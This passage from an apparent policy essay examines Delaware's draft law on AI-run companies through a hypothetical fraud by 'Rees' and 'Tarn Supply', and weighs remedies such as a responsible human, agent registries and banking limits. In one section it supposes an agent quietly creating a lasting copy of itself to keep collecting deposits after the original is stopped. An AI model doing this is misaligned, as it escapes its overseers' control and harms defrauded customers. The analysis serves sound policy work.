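But the argument about moving offshore assumes that the businesses most likely to leave would choose the sandbox instead. Honest firms might, because they want legal certainty and customers who trust them. Someone planning a fraud would have little reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say the trial will give legislators "a full record", but if most participants are honest volunteers, the record will contain little evidence about evasion.

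The sponsors also have interests of their own. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new kind of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of those revenues, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. The Secretary of State would promote the AIC, set its minimum capital, help decide who may form one and decide when to end one. Giving one office all these roles makes premise 3 less certain, because closing a prominent AIC would embarrass the office that admitted it.

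Critics disagree about whether the draft protects owners too much or too little. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. Jenkins is more troubled that anyone wants to protect such owners at all. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Lipton and Baker could both be right, about different owners. The duty to add capital might cost a wealthy company far more than it expected, while an LLC with an empty bank account would lose nothing.

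Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre object to any AI-run company, partly because it has no person who can go to prison. Delaware's draft leaves criminal law in force, so prosecutors could charge Rees, but they would have to prove what Rees knew. Chesterman fears that personhood for AI would let people "hide behind synthetic fronts". Tarn Supply fits that description even though its agent is not a legal person, because Rees is behind two companies and a program.

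There is opposition in Washington too. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot reports that Comer warned the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

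### Charters from other jurisdictions

Delaware can dissolve Tarn Supply but cannot stop another government from chartering Rees's next company. Section 8012 would let Delaware's committee make agreements with foreign regulators under which each side admits the other's companies. These agreements could also commit each side to refuse anyone whose company the other had dissolved, but the draft does not require this.

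Rees could try Argentina instead. In June 2026 its president, Javier Milei, argued for "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times, while conceding that letting AI systems exercise independent judgement "entails real risks" (Brakel 2026, *Should AIs be people too?*). But Argentina's bill would expose a human promoter to unlimited liability, which is stricter than Delaware's draft, under which the owner names a human representative who is not liable for the company's debts. Rees would have to find a promoter willing to accept that liability, though someone with few possessions might agree for a fee.

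Brakel also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that legal personhood for AI would allow "corporations without humans" that could become the most successful in the world, lobbying politicians and suing people with "no human behind". Argentina's proposal would partly address this by requiring humans in named roles, and Delaware's by requiring an owner, though the owner could be a company that belongs to another company.

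Harari's deeper concern is power, which dissolution for wrongdoing does little to address. A court would have no grounds to dissolve a company that became rich legally. The company could spend its profits on lobbying to keep the law favourable, and a state that depended on its fees might be easily persuaded. Delaware's legislature could still repeal the AIC law, but doing so would become harder as more of the state's income came from AICs.

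The Marshall Islands already registers organisations governed by software, and several American states recognise businesses governed through blockchain software. If Rees moved the business to a Marshall Islands company, Delaware's order would still have ended the Delaware registration, and a receiver might have recovered some of the money. Restaurant owners might also hesitate to send a deposit to an unfamiliar company in the Pacific. An honest supplier would suffer more from that hesitation than Rees, who needs only a few careless customers.

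Delaware could also forbid the new company to do business in the state and sue it if it ignored the ban. But the company would have no shop or warehouse there to close, and a judgment would be worth little unless the company had assets that an American court could seize.

### State bans on AI personhood and California's AB 316

State bans on AI personhood, such as Idaho's (2022) and Utah's (2024), would probably not affect Tarn Supply, because its agent only manages the company. States generally recognise companies chartered in other states, so Tarn Supply could probably still sell ovens in Utah.

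The draft blurs the distinction in its definition of "person", which includes an AI agent when the word refers to an AIC's manager. This seems to be a drafting convenience that lets the ordinary rules about managers apply to software. The definition gives the agent no property and no right to sue on its own behalf, but a lawyer in a state with a ban might still use it to challenge an AIC.

The bans are probably popular. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The poll does not necessarily measure opinion of AICs, which could have human owners and give the agent no rights of its own.

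California's AB 316, which stops people from blaming an AI system they developed, modified or used, is more useful to victims. Suppose the agent begins selling real ovens, and one it failed to check burns a cook in Los Angeles. The cook could sue Tarn Holdings for setting up the agent carelessly, and Tarn Holdings could not simply blame the agent. Delaware's draft would allow this suit, because section 81-302 does not protect owners from liability for their own conduct.

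AB 316 removes a defence, but it does not make an owner liable for its company's debts. Section 81-104 of the draft leaves that question to Delaware law. A Californian restaurant that had bought from Tarn Supply would also have to sue in Delaware, where a court might not apply the Californian rule. The cook never agreed to sue there, so AB 316 would help people like the cook more than it would help Tarn Supply's customers.

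### Comparing the proposed repairs

Hoel and Aguirre propose to require a responsible human for every company, register AI agents and cut unaccountable companies off from banks. How well each would work against Rees depends on how Rees tries to return:

| Repair | Rees opens an ordinary Delaware LLC | Rees pays a stranger to front a company | Rees registers in the Marshall Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
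| Responsible human | Officials can recognise Rees and hold Rees liable | Fails unless someone shows that the stranger has no real control | Works only if American officials can enforce it against a foreign company |
| Registry of agents | Links the agent to Rees if Rees registers it honestly | Names the wrong human | Works if customers and websites refuse unregistered agents |
| Limits on banking | Little effect unless banks learn of the dissolution | Bank checks may expose the stranger | Strong, because American customers usually pay through banks |

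The responsible human would need "real control". This would have to mean being able to stop the agent, since approving every decision would defeat the purpose of using one. To stop agents, the human would also need to know which ones were running.

*Law at the Speed of AI* explains why that is difficult. An agent can create further agents, some for a single task and others as lasting copies with their own work. Nobody has to register these agents or record the authority under which they act, and the responsible person may not know they exist. If Tarn Supply's agent had created a copy to collect deposits under another name, Rees could stop the original and truthfully say so while the copy carried on. Delaware's draft requires the AI manager to document every action in a signed record, which might reveal the copy, but it does not require anyone to register the copy.

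A registry could therefore miss the agents that matter most unless it included every lasting copy. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose avoids some of this work because the company is answerable however many agents it uses. That is better for a restaurant seeking compensation, which needs a defendant more than the name of a particular program. A registry of agents would be more useful afterwards, when officials want to know whether a new company's agent came from a dissolved one. The two would work better together than either alone.

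Limits on banking have the widest reach, because they can affect companies that Delaware has no power to dissolve. But a company can avoid banks if its customers will pay in a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to keep a fixed value. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Governor Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to Delaware's sandbox, according to Spotlight Delaware. The draft is stricter. An AIC must hold its minimum capital in money, bank deposits or short-term securities, which probably excludes most stablecoins, though it may still accept them from customers.

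Delaware could deal with much of Rees's scheme without waiting for a national registry. The draft could require applicants to name their ultimate owners, and could have a receiver wind up any AIC that officials dissolve for wrongdoing. The receiver could take custody of the agent's instructions and memory, and a court could forbid the owners to use copies. A French-style offence of re-creating a dissolved organisation would let prosecutors charge owners who used them anyway. But these rules would have to cover ordinary LLCs run by AI agents as well as AICs, or Rees could avoid them by never applying to the sandbox.
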